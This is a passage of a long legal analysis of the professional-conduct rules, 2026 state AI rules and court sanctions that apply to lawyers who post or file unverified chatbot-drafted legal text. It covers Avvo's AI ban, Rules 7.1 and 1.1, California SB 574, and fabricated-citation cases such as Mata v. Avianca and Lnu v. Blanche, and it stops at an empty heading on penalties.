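Model Rule 8.4(c) defines professional misconduct to include conduct involving "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation". The rule also applies outside client work, so a lawyer can break it while marketing a practice.

Under Avvo's wording, a lawyer who posts an answer asserts that AI did not generate it. A lawyer who posts chatbot text therefore makes a false statement, knowing where the text came from. The lawyer also stands to gain from it. Avvo describes answering questions as a way "to display your legal acumen", and a reader choosing a lawyer could reasonably treat a thoughtful answer as a sample of the author's knowledge. A complaint on these grounds would not depend on whether the answer was legally correct.

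The lawyer could reply that they never made this statement in any ordinary sense, because they only pasted in an answer and clicked a button. The click counted as a statement only under a clause that few people read, and a lawyer who had not read it did not know they were asserting anything about AI. That could matter a great deal, because courts often require knowledge, intent or at least recklessness to find dishonesty, although the standard varies by state.

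The lawyer could add that lawyers have long put their names on text drafted by others. Partners publish articles that associates wrote, and firms hire agencies to write their blogs. Readers ordinarily take the name to mean that the lawyer stands behind the text, and a lawyer who has corrected a chatbot's draft line by line can honestly say so.

The comparison with ghostwriting is persuasive on a site with no AI rule, where a lawyer who posts makes no claim about who or what wrote the text. It is weaker on Avvo, which has told posters that it bans AI-generated text. The argument that the lawyer never read the terms is better, though a disciplinary panel may have little patience with a lawyer who did not read a contract. It also fails once the lawyer knows about the ban. A lawyer who keeps posting chatbot text after a warning is knowingly making a false assertion, and one who tells Avvo's staff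 "I wrote this myself" has lied outright. If the lawyer edited the text heavily, there is real doubt about whether AI "generated" the final version, and a disciplinary authority that needs clear and convincing evidence would struggle to prove that it did.

Two early bar documents on AI leave the question open. The Florida Bar's advisory *Opinion 24-1* (2024) does not cite the state's version of Rule 8.4(c). A New York State Bar Association task force cited Rule 8.4 in its *AI & Generative AI Guidelines* (2024), but only for the principle that lawyers cannot use others to do what they may not do themselves. The outcome of a complaint based on Avvo's clause would probably depend on how the lawyer's state has treated other kinds of false statements.

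The Florida Bar warned that failing to verify AI research can violate another honesty rule, the duty of truthfulness to others. The Model Rules version, Rule 4.1, applies when a lawyer representing a client knowingly makes a false statement of material fact or law. It is unlikely to cover most forum answers, because a lawyer who answers a stranger's question usually isn't representing anyone in the matter, and one who trusted a chatbot didn't know the answer was false.

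### When an answer is a statement about the lawyer

Model Rule 7.1 forbids lawyers from making false or misleading communications about themselves or their services. New York adopted very similar wording when it amended its rule in May 2026. Under the amended rule, a lawyer breaks the ban by materially misstating "fact or law", or by leaving out something without which the rest would materially mislead readers (New York Courts, 2026).

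New York's earlier rule applied to advertisements, and the New York State Bar Association explained that a communication about a lawyer's services counted as one only if its primary purpose was to get the lawyer hired. The ethics committee of NYCLA, Manhattan's county bar association, generally supported the change and described the proposed rules as simpler and less restrictive. However, the new wording may be stricter in one respect for lawyers who answer questions online. They could previously argue that an answer's main purpose was to educate the public, but the amended ban on misleading communications has no primary-purpose test.

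Rule 7.1 still applies only to communications about the lawyer or the lawyer's services. Suppose the lawyer in the sidewalk example posts only "You have three years to sue." This misstates the law, but it is about a deadline rather than the lawyer or the lawyer's services. On the most natural reading, the rule's phrase "fact or law" describes how a communication about a lawyer can mislead and does not extend the rule to every misstatement of law. By contrast, a lawyer who wrote "State law requires you to hire a lawyer before you can file a claim, and I can start today" would be misstating the law to sell a service, which Rule 7.1 clearly covers.

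A disciplinary authority could also read Rule 7.1 more broadly. The answer appears beside the lawyer's photograph and contact details on a site that lawyers use for marketing, so the authority could treat the whole page as a communication about the lawyer's services and the wrong deadline as a material misrepresentation in it. Rule 7.1 does not require the lawyer to know that the statement is false, so an honest mistake would not be a complete defense. But this reading would make every legal error in a lawyer's blog or newspaper column an advertising violation, and the competence rules more obviously cover errors of law. The broader reading is more plausible if the answer also promotes the lawyer.

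Chatbots can add that promotion to a draft, and a lawyer who checks only the law could miss it. If a lawyer tells a chatbot to answer "as an experienced New York injury lawyer", the draft may begin, "In my years of handling claims against the city". If the lawyer has never handled one, that sentence breaks Rule 7.1 even if every deadline in the answer is correct. The amended New York rule also restricts statements that imply certification as a specialist, and Florida prohibits advertisements that characterize a lawyer's skills or experience unless the description is objectively verifiable.

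Accurate answers could also mislead readers. A comment to Model Rule 7.1 treats a true statement as misleading if it is substantially likely to lead a reasonable person to an unfounded conclusion about the lawyer or the lawyer's services. If a divorce lawyer uses a chatbot to post dozens of polished answers about immigration, tax and bankruptcy, readers may well conclude that the lawyer is competent in those fields. A single answer would hardly support a complaint, but a long series might, together with a profile listing those fields as practice areas.

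### What Florida and New York say about AI in advertising

The advertising advice in Florida's opinion mainly concerns chatbots that talk to potential clients on a law firm's website. The lawyer is responsible if the chatbot gives misleading information or is too intrusive or coercive. Lawyers may advertise that they use generative AI, but they can't claim that theirs is better than other lawyers' unless that is objectively verifiable. The opinion also recommends that lawyers consider screening questions to limit what the chatbot tells people who already have a lawyer. Someone who posts a question on a forum may have a lawyer too, and a person drafting an answer from the question alone often can't tell.

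The New York task force's 2024 guidelines apply more directly to forum answers. Under Rule 7.1, the task force tells lawyers, "You are responsible for all content that you post publicly", including content from AI tools. This covers a forum answer whether or not it counts as an advertisement. The task force also tells lawyers not to use AI to automatically generate "chat board posts or other forms of solicitation". Reading a question and then asking a chatbot for a draft is different from connecting an AI agent to a forum's email alerts and letting it reply to every new question. A lawyer who lets an agent reply this way risks breaking the guideline if the replies solicit work, and has not seen the answers that appear under their name.

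New York's guidance no longer discusses Rule 7.1 under the heading "Advertising", as it did in 2024. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on October 31, 2026, instead uses the heading "Communications Concerning a Lawyer's Services" for Guideline 12A. This matches the title of the amended rule, and a lawyer can no longer assume that the subject is limited to material that looks like an advertisement. Guideline 13A covers solicitation separately.

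### Telling readers that AI drafted the answer

Florida requires a chatbot that communicates with clients or other people to identify itself as an AI program and not a lawyer or employee of the firm, so that people do not think they are talking to a human. A forum answer is different because a lawyer chose to post it and is accountable for it. The New York State Bar Association reported that the New York task force advised lawyers to tell clients when they use AI tools in their cases, but most forum readers are not clients. Neither the Florida opinion nor the task force's 2024 guidelines call for labels on AI-drafted text that lawyers post themselves. Martindale-Avvo notes that advertising rules vary by state, and that a bar association may require accurate website content even if it does not require lawyers to disclose AI use.

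The best argument for disclosure rests on Rule 7.1's provision on omissions, since a lawyer's name on an answer implies that the lawyer considered the question. A reader loses little by not knowing that AI wrote the first draft if the lawyer checked it against the law and corrected it. If the lawyer posted the draft unread, the lack of review matters more to the reader than the use of AI. A label that says only "Drafted with AI" does not reveal that lack of review, and may even suggest that a lawyer revised the draft.

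An honest label for an unread draft would say, "A chatbot wrote this and I have not checked it." Few lawyers would want that label on their answers, and readers could get the same answer from a chatbot themselves. "Drafted with AI and reviewed by a lawyer" is more attractive, but it adds a second false statement if no one reviewed the draft. Even a truthful label does not help on Avvo, because a lawyer who adds one admits that the answer breaks the site's rules.

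## What bar rules require before a lawyer relies on AI output

A lawyer who posts a chatbot's draft without checking it can break the conduct rules, even if the site allows AI text and the lawyer makes no false claim about who wrote it. That risk comes mainly from the duty of competence. Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024, is the best-known account of how that duty applies to AI, but it is only advisory. In 2026, three state supreme courts, New York's court system and the California legislature wrote their own texts on AI output, some of them binding. The drafters mostly had clients and court filings in mind, and their wording does not always cover a free answer to a stranger.

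### Formal Opinion 512

The committee reasoned from Model Rule 1.1, which requires lawyers to represent clients competently. A lawyer who uses generative AI needs a reasonable understanding of what the tool can do and how it can fail. According to LawSites' *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), lawyers can gain this understanding themselves or draw on someone else's expertise, and they have to keep up as the technology changes. A lawyer who drafts forum answers with a chatbot would need to know at least whether it searches the web before answering, and that a wrong deadline in its output can read as fluently as a right one.

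The committee warned lawyers not to rely on or submit AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". How much is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. A tool built for legal practice may need less checking than a general-purpose chatbot. So may a modest task such as generating ideas, especially if the lawyer's past experience with the tool gives good reason to trust it. In the committee's example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large number of contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already read a sample and found the tool's summaries of those contracts accurate.

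A chatbot's answer to a forum question needs much more checking on this scale because the tool is not built for law, the output is a statement of law that a stranger may act on, and no colleague or judge will look at it first. Ten correct drafts in a row are weak evidence that lighter checking is safe. If the chatbot gets the deadline wrong in one answer out of 20, it still has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of getting ten in a row right. At that error rate, a run of correct answers becomes less than 5% likely only when it reaches 59, and the lawyer would have to check all 59 properly to know that they were correct.

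Even 59 correct answers would be evidence only about similar questions. A sample of contracts from one deal is informative because those contracts tend to resemble each other. Forum questions come from different states and fields of law, and a chatbot that gets ordinary injury deadlines right may still miss the special rules for claims against a city.

The committee held lawyers fully responsible for their work, whatever level of review they choose. It also ruled out leaving some tasks to the tool alone, including giving clients legal advice and negotiating their claims. A lawyer who posts an unread draft telling the asker what to do is leaving legal advice to the tool, which the opinion forbids if the asker has become a client.

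The committee suggested that lawyers may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently. The Rhode Island Supreme Court's 2026 guidelines compare AI with email, which was once a novelty and later changed what clients could expect of a competent lawyer. If AI is to become part of competent practice, the duty to check its output cannot be so heavy that a careful lawyer would never use it.

### Court rules and conduct rules in 2026

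Colorado's Supreme Court approved three changes to its conduct rules on January 8, 2026. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), whose authors include a justice of that court, describes Colorado as the first American jurisdiction to adopt AI-specific amendments to its ethics rules. Under new paragraph 20A in the introductory Scope section, a lawyer who uses technology in delivering legal services "may be held accountable for a resulting violation of these Rules". A new comment 9 to Rule 1.1 lists ten rules that AI use can affect, including Rule 7.1 on communications about a lawyer's services, and states that relying on technology does not diminish the duty to exercise independent judgment in representing a client. The court also revised comment 8 to match the American Bar Association's wording on keeping up with the benefits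 and risks of relevant technologies.

None of the three Colorado texts mentions verification. To discipline a Colorado lawyer over an AI-drafted answer, the authorities would have to show that the answer broke some other rule, just as they would if the lawyer had written it unaided.

New York and Florida chose narrower rules with a definite test. Under Part 161 of New York's court rules, in force since June 1, 2026, lawyers who use AI to prepare court papers must review them carefully and "independently ensure" that they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Effective June 1, 2026, The New York State Unified Court System* (2026), the rule does not require lawyers to disclose their use of AI, though individual judges can set their own requirements.

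In Florida, anyone who signs a court filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) added those words to rule 2.515, effective June 15, 2026, for lawyers and people who represent themselves. Another part of the rule covers only what the signer knows or believes, but the new representation has no such limit, so a signer who checked carefully and still missed a false citation has made an inaccurate representation. Sanctions are optional, so the judge can take that care into account. The court also barred local courts from requiring people to disclose AI use or certify AI-assisted filings, to replace a patchwork of local orders.

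The Rhode Island Supreme Court's order *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (June 17, 2026) amended a comment on competence to refer to "existing and developing technology". The court also issued interim guidelines on generative AI, which it said do not carry the force of law. The guidelines are stricter than the comment and say that before submitting or filing AI-assisted work, a lawyer must check its accuracy, verify citations and statements of fact or law, and correct any errors. A lawyer may consult AI as they would a treatise or an outside expert, but should not substitute its output for their own advice.

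### California's proposed comments and new statute

California is changing its conduct rules and its statutes at the same time. In August 2025, the state's Supreme Court directed the State Bar to consider moving its existing AI guidance into the comments to the conduct rules. A State Bar committee then drafted changes to six rules on competence, client communication, confidentiality, candor toward courts, and supervision of lawyers and other staff. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) told the State Bar's trustees in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that the changes affect only the comments, not the text of the rules.

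California's proposed duty to verify AI output became narrower between the two rounds of public comment. The first draft, covered in LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), applied to output used "in connection with representing a client". The committee revised the draft after the first comment round closed in May, and in June approved the new version for a second round. Under the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers would have to exercise professional judgment about what they put into a tool and what comes out. The express duty to verify now applies to citations, so a lawyer who cites legal authority to a client or to other parties "must verify the accuracy and existence of cited authorities". A separate comment on candor would require lawyers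 to make sure that no authority they cite to a court is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The second comment period closed on August 6, 2026, and the changes cannot take effect unless the California Supreme Court adopts them.

California's legislature moved faster, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on September 30. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. A lawyer who uses AI "to assist in the practice of law" must take reasonable steps to verify the accuracy of its output, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct errors in any material the lawyer uses. The duty is part of the State Bar Act, which governs lawyers' licenses, so a breach can lead to discipline.

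"Reasonable steps" leaves room for judgment. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, quotes the law firm Holland & Knight's view that verification may mean confirming that an authority exists, is still good law and supports the lawyer's point. The firm also reads the ban on delegation as allowing lawyers to use AI for research and drafting, as long as the legal judgment remains theirs.

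The statute is stricter about court filings. A lawyer responsible for a filing must have personally verified every citation in it, whether the citation came from AI, a junior colleague or an old brief. An earlier version also required the lawyer to have read the authorities, according to *SB 574 Advances*, an article by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. Legislators removed the words "read and" before passing the bill, but a lawyer probably still can't confirm that a case supports a point without reading at least the relevant part of it.

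### Guidance for AI agents

An AI agent can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. California's updated practical guidance, which the State Bar's trustees approved in May 2026, tells lawyers not to let agents "communicate legal advice" without meaningful supervision and review. Mohebbi and Brewer say a system needs more oversight the more it can do on its own. A lawyer who lets an agent post tailored forum answers without reading them first is ignoring California's guidance.

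The Florida Bar is considering a similar opinion. Robert (2026) reported on December 3, in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, that the draft would advise lawyers never to have AI agents take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. It also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program. The bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on the draft in the second week of December, and its board of governors would probably hold a final vote in the spring.

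The New York State Bar Association's guidelines of October 31, 2026 cover verification and diligence in Guideline 3A, AI agents in Guideline 9E, and AI systems that deal with the public in Guideline 10A. The guidelines are advisory, so the binding AI rule for New York lawyers is the court system's rule on filings.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Force | What the lawyer must check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
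| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | AI output, to a degree that suits the tool and task | Before relying on it or submitting it |
| Colorado Scope 20A and Rule 1.1 comments | Part of the state's conduct rules since January 8, 2026 | Nothing specific; the lawyer must exercise independent judgment | While representing a client |
| New York Part 161 | Binding court rule since June 1, 2026 | That AI-assisted papers contain no fabricated material | Before submitting them to a court |
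| Florida rule 2.515 | Binding court rule since June 15, 2026 | That authorities exist and the citations are accurate | On filing |
| Rhode Island interim guidelines | Advisory | Citations and statements of fact or law | Before submitting or filing work |
| California draft comments | Proposed | That authorities exist and the citations are accurate | When citing them to a court, a client or other parties |
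| California SB 574 | Statute, from January 1, 2027 | Accuracy of AI output; every citation in a court filing | When using AI to assist in the practice of law; before filing |
| New York State Bar guidelines | Advisory | AI-assisted work | When relying on that work |
| Florida draft opinion on agents | Proposed, and advisory if adopted | That no agent does work requiring a lawyer's own judgment | When assigning tasks to an agent |

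The third column matters because an answer can cite a real law correctly and still be wrong for the person asking. In the sidewalk example, suppose the chatbot had written, "Under section 214 of the Civil Practice Law and Rules, you have three years to sue." Section 214 is still in force and does set a three-year limit for ordinary injury suits, but the answer is wrong for this asker because the claim is against the city. In a Florida court filing, the citation would still satisfy the signer's representation. It would probably also satisfy the verification duty in California's draft comment on competence.

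A chatbot can also state a deadline without citing anything, and a rule about citations doesn't apply to that statement. Rhode Island's guidelines and SB 574 are better suited to forum answers because they cover incorrect statements of law as well as incorrect citations. Formal Opinion 512 also covers incorrect statements of law, since its standard applies to output in general.

### The dispute over the standard

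State bars generally agree that lawyers have to check AI output. Internet For Lawyers (2026), which keeps a list of state bar guidance, counts verification among the common themes. There is less agreement on how demanding the duty should be and whether it should be specific to AI.

The Mississippi Bar's Ethics Opinion 267, from 2024, uses the phrase "trust but verify", which critics have attacked. One weakness of the phrase as a standard for chatbots is that a lawyer who trusts a draft may look only for confirmation. Someone who checks the sidewalk answer that way will find section 214 and stop, while a lawyer who starts from doubt is more likely to ask whether claims against a city follow different rules. The phrase also doesn't specify how much checking is enough. Still, few readers would take it as permission to skip the check, and it is easier to remember than "an appropriate degree of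 independent verification", which is no more precise.

A standard can also be too strict. Suppose a lawyer needs 30 minutes to research and write a forum answer by hand, but only 20 with a chatbot: five to get a draft and 15 to check it. If the rules required the full 30 minutes of research on top of the draft, using AI would take five minutes longer than working by hand. Careful lawyers would stop using it, while careless ones would carry on and answer more questions than everyone else. The lawyers most likely to be wrong would then rank highest on the Justia leaderboard.

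According to *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026), an article by the software vendor Captain Compliance, the New York guidelines let lawyers bill clients for checking AI output but not for the time AI saved. Nobody pays lawyers for that checking when they answer questions on a public legal forum.

Those who don't want to discourage useful tools often favor a technology-neutral duty, under which lawyers answer for the quality of their work however they produce it. Colorado's drafters took this approach because they wanted to avoid amending the rules each time the technology changed, and because they thought AI could help people who cannot afford a lawyer. They described their amendments as "modest and neutral", neither encouraging nor discouraging AI. Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework* reports that a New York City Bar Association committee called for something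 more specific, a national framework on AI within the Model Rules.

There is a strong argument for rules that apply whether or not a lawyer used AI. The person who fell on the sidewalk loses the claim whether the wrong deadline came from a chatbot, an old textbook or the lawyer's memory, and a duty that depends on the source would lead to disputes about what counts as AI. But Colorado's text is so general that a lawyer who doesn't already know how chatbots fail learns little from it about what to do. Florida's rule is a better model because it states what has to be true, without mentioning AI, and applies to everyone who signs a filing. A similar rule for public answers might require lawyers to have a current source for every deadline or rule they state, but none of the 2026 texts includes such a requirement.

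### When the asker is not a client

Model Rule 1.1 reads, "A lawyer shall provide competent representation to a client." Someone who posts a question and gets a general answer is usually not a client, although a tailored answer can make them one. According to the introduction to the Model Rules, most duties of the client-lawyer relationship begin only after a person has asked for legal services and the lawyer has agreed to provide them. On the ordinary reading, a lawyer who posts a wrong general answer to a non-client has not broken Rule 1.1, even if they did not check it.

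Formal Opinion 512 and Colorado's comments interpret Rule 1.1, which concerns representing a client, so their verification guidance has the same limit where it depends on that rule. New York's Guideline 3A links verification to diligence, but Rule 1.3, the diligence rule, also concerns "representing a client". The New York and Florida court rules cover filings, which do not include forum answers.

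As a result, the more carefully a lawyer avoids individual advice, the weaker the duty to check becomes, even though a general answer may mislead many more readers than a private email would. One reason for the weaker duty is that lawyers also write books and newspaper columns, and disciplining them for every mistake would discourage useful public writing. But an author usually has an editor and time for corrections, while a lawyer can post a chatbot's draft within a minute of reading the question.

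California's second draft refers to citing authority "to a client or to other parties", which may narrow the gap if "other parties" is read broadly enough to include a stranger on a forum. A narrower reading is more natural, because "parties" in legal writing usually means the people on the various sides of a case or deal. The draft also refers to section 6068(d) of the Business and Professions Code, which requires lawyers to use only truthful means in maintaining the causes entrusted to them. A person asking a question on a forum has generally not entrusted a cause to anyone.

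California's existing Rule 1.1 is a better basis for a complaint. It forbids a lawyer to "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly fail to perform legal services with competence". The rule does not use the word "client", so the dispute would be over whether a forum answer is a legal service. A single honest mistake would not be enough, but a lawyer who posted dozens of AI drafts without reading them could have trouble denying that the failures were reckless or repeated.

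SB 574 will go further for California lawyers, because it covers AI that assists "in the practice of law". In *Birbrower* (1998), the state's Supreme Court treated legal advice as the practice of law even when no lawsuit was involved, so a tailored answer would probably fall under the statute even if the asker never became a client.

A general answer is harder to classify. The statute also requires lawyers to consider disclosing AI use when they create "content provided to the public", so the legislature evidently expected it to cover some public writing. But the duty applies only to lawyers using AI to assist in the practice of law, and explaining a general rule may not qualify. *SB 574* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described a different problem, in which lawyers and judges were "carelessly relying on errant outputs" and damaging the legal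 system. A court could therefore conclude that legislators were not thinking about forums. California lawyers would be unwise to rely on that, since the clause on public content has no exception for forums.

The same statute bars lawyers from entering "confidential, personal identifying, and other nonpublic information" into an AI system that does not restrict access to the lawyer and people the lawyer has authorized. Its definition of personal identifying information includes medical information, which a public forum question about a broken wrist contains. The phrase "other nonpublic information" suggests that the ban covers only information that is not already public, which would permit pasting the question, but a strictly literal reading would forbid it. An easy precaution is to leave out the injury, since the deadline for suing seldom depends on which bone the person broke.

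### Rules that still apply

Lawyers also owe competence to some people who are not yet clients. Model Rule 1.18 deals mainly with confidentiality and conflicts, but one of its comments refers lawyers to Rule 1.1 for the duty of competence when they help a prospective client with the merits of a matter. If the person who fell emails the lawyer about hiring them, and the lawyer replies with a chatbot's unverified deadline, the lawyer cannot safely argue that competence was not yet required. Model Rule 6.5 relaxes the conflict rules for brief advice through nonprofit and court programs, but its comments treat the people who receive that advice as clients, so a lawyer volunteering on ABA Free Legal Answers should expect the full duty of competence to apply.

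Rule 7.1 still prohibits misleading marketing to other strangers, and Rule 8.4(c) still prohibits dishonesty toward them. But neither rule imposes a general duty of accuracy, and a lawyer who posts an AI draft without reading it does not knowingly misstate a deadline that the draft gets wrong.

The Rhode Island Supreme Court's guidelines are unusually strict about unintentional errors. They state that the prohibitions in the rules on candor to courts, truthfulness to third persons and dishonesty apply to "intentional as well as unintentional statements and actions". Read literally, this means an honest error on a forum could be misconduct. But the guidelines also describe the candor rule as covering false statements that a lawyer makes knowingly, and the model version of the truthfulness rule requires knowledge too. The court made the guidelines advisory, so the wording of the rules should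 prevail. A Rhode Island lawyer still has more reason than most to check AI output, because the quoted sentence shows how the state's highest court currently views careless statements.

Lawyers are also responsible for the people who post on their behalf. Model Rule 5.3 requires a lawyer who supervises nonlawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. If a marketing assistant uses a chatbot to answer questions under the lawyer's name, the lawyer cannot avoid responsibility for a false claim about the lawyer's experience by showing that the assistant posted it. The rule offers less protection against a plain error of law in an answer to a non-client, because it holds the assistant to the lawyer's standards, and the lawyer may have owed that reader no duty of competence under the Model Rules.

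It can also be unclear which state's rules apply. For conduct outside a court case, Model Rule 8.5 applies the rules of the place where the lawyer acted, or of another place if the conduct had its main effect there. A California lawyer who answers a New Yorker's question from an office in Los Angeles could arguably be subject to either state's conduct rules. The choice could decide the outcome, because California's statutory duty to verify AI output, which takes effect in January 2027, does not mention clients, while New York's binding AI rule for lawyers covers only court papers.

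## Court sanctions and discipline for unverified AI output

The first widely known case of lawyers relying on a chatbot was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Damien Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, that the judge punished them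 partly for "doubling down" instead of correcting the record.

### How many cases there are

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*), and 2,334 by November 23 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In each entry, a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material or, in a few cases, discussed an unconfirmed allegation. Some entries involved no punishment because the judge only issued a warning or asked for an explanation.

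Most of the people in the database represented themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on October 12, 2026 and found 885 self-represented litigants and 587 lawyers among the 1,492 American entries. The lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and 2026 already had 361. Only 116 of the 587 are flagged for a professional sanction. The database lists a monetary amount, which can be a fine or the other side's legal fees, for 158 of the lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000.

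Self-represented people have no licence to lose, but a judge can still fine them or dismiss their case. They make up an even larger share in Canada, at 81% of the decisions that Toronto lawyer Tom Macintosh Zheng has collected, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). In the United Kingdom, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached its hundredth suspected or confirmed case in late October.

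The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases "all things considered".

Some of the fall probably comes from delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 entries in total date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions that Charlotin had not yet listed. The counts for recent quarters will presumably keep growing. A drop from 376 to 200 would still be hard to explain by delay alone.

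Besides the invented cases, Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Citing section 214 for the New York City sidewalk claim would be this kind of error. Better models could reduce invented cases more than they reduce these errors.

### The Ninth Circuit's six-month suspension

In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two California immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, from practicing before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Their opening brief for three asylum seekers cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real opinions that do not contain them.

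The government's lawyers did not mention the invented cases in their answering brief. Rounds noticed them while preparing for oral argument. Sethi then filed a motion that called them "typographical errors" and asked to substitute two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases had different volume and page numbers, and neither supported the main point for which the brief had cited its fake counterpart.

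At the argument, the judges asked Rounds whether AI might have produced the errors. Rounds denied it three times, then conceded that it was "possible". A law graduate who was not yet licensed had actually written the brief, and no lawyer at the firm had read the cases the graduate cited. The court looked at two of Sethi's briefs in other appeals and found five more citations to nonexistent cases. One was "Eduardo v. Garland" again, with the same volume and page number.

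Sethi and Rounds eventually accepted that AI was probably responsible, and said that the firm had banned it. The court considered the ban irrelevant because lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a brief, not when someone drafts it. In its view, it generally does not matter whether a false citation came from a chatbot or a person, although the source does matter to the duty of candor toward courts. The judges inferred that both lawyers had known the typing-error explanation was false. If they had admitted the AI use and apologized in the first motion, the court wrote, "lesser sanctions may have been warranted".

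The fines were small compared with the rest of the order. Sethi and Rounds had to send a copy of it to their clients, the opposing lawyers and the presiding judge in every pending case. For two years, every filing from anyone at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether the author used AI, and which tool. The court also sent the order to the State Bar of California for possible further proceedings.

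The Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the Justice Department and hears appeals from immigration judges, soon adopted Sethi's suspension. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), published as a precedent on October 1, the Board suspended him for the same six months, starting on June 13, from practice before the Board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. This is reciprocal discipline, in which one authority adopts another's penalty without retrying the facts.

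Sethi argued that clients would suffer and that a duty to disclose AI use or verify citations would be enough to protect the public. The board found the claims of hardship speculative and the Ninth Circuit's findings too serious for a lesser penalty. Sethi also unsuccessfully disputed having knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit. The firm mainly handles immigration matters, so the board's order probably took away far more of Sethi's work than the suspension from one appeals court did.

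### An indefinite suspension in Ohio

On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer. The AI cases that lead the headline of Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) were one part of a complaint that covered five client matters.

The AI issue arose in a security company's lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. The city asked a federal court to dismiss the suit in April 2025, and Wilson filed a brief in reply. About two weeks later, the city told the court that four cases cited in the brief did not exist and that some quotations did not appear in the opinions cited. The judge ordered Wilson to produce the four cases or explain why she could not. She sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing, she offered three other cases with different details, and admitted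 using AI only when the judge asked.

The court fined Wilson $7,500 in October 2025. It also found that she had misrepresented seven real cases. Wilson agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. By then, she had also not sent the order to the state court where the lawsuit began, although the judge had required her to.

The rest of the complaint was about neglected clients, incompetent work and false statements to courts. A couple who hired Wilson for a dispute over a commercial roof later won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, and a court ordered her to pay more than $14,000 to the roofing company's lawyer. The AI fine is a little over 1% of the $647,000 she owes in total. Judging by how other courts have treated such lawyers, a lawyer with no other violations who had admitted the problem at once would probably have kept their licence.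 The case therefore doesn't show that four invented citations alone lead to an indefinite suspension.

### Decisions from Canada and the United Kingdom

The Ontario case of Mary Hyun-Sook Lee, known as Jisuh Lee, is a better guide to the penalty for AI misconduct alone, because Lee had a clean record over 30 years. Mach (2026) reports in *‘Out of character’* that Lee used ChatGPT to write a factum (a written argument) in a family law matter. Justice Frederick Myers could not find several of the cases it cited. Lee first told the judge that she had not used ChatGPT, then wrote that her staff had used it without her knowledge. She repeated the claim about her staff to the Law Society of Ontario and refused to name the person responsible. In fact, she had written the factum herself and had not employed an associate since 2020.

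In July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended Lee for six months and ordered her to pay the law society $10,000. Lee and the law society had jointly proposed the length of the suspension. The tribunal said that using AI to prepare court documents is not misconduct in itself, and that Lee's error was failing to check the result. It was "extremely troubled" by the lies. The mitigating factors were her remorse, her inexperience with ChatGPT, and her continued representation of the client for free after legal aid withdrew its funding. Lee also faces separate contempt proceedings.

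England's Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck Abishek Kumar off the register of foreign lawyers (Dino, 2026, *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*). Kumar already faced disciplinary charges over a criminal conviction for employing someone who was not allowed to work in the UK. His written answer to those charges contained AI-generated citations and misleading quotations, which the regulator spotted. Kumar admitted using AI, then sent an email explaining the mistakes. He had also drafted the email with AI, and it contained more false citations.

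The regulator did not accuse Kumar of dishonesty, but the tribunal said that either the conviction or the AI misuse alone would have justified striking him off. Its position is harsher than most American decisions on honest mistakes, although Kumar repeated his mistake after the regulator had pointed it out.

### What raises or lowers the penalty

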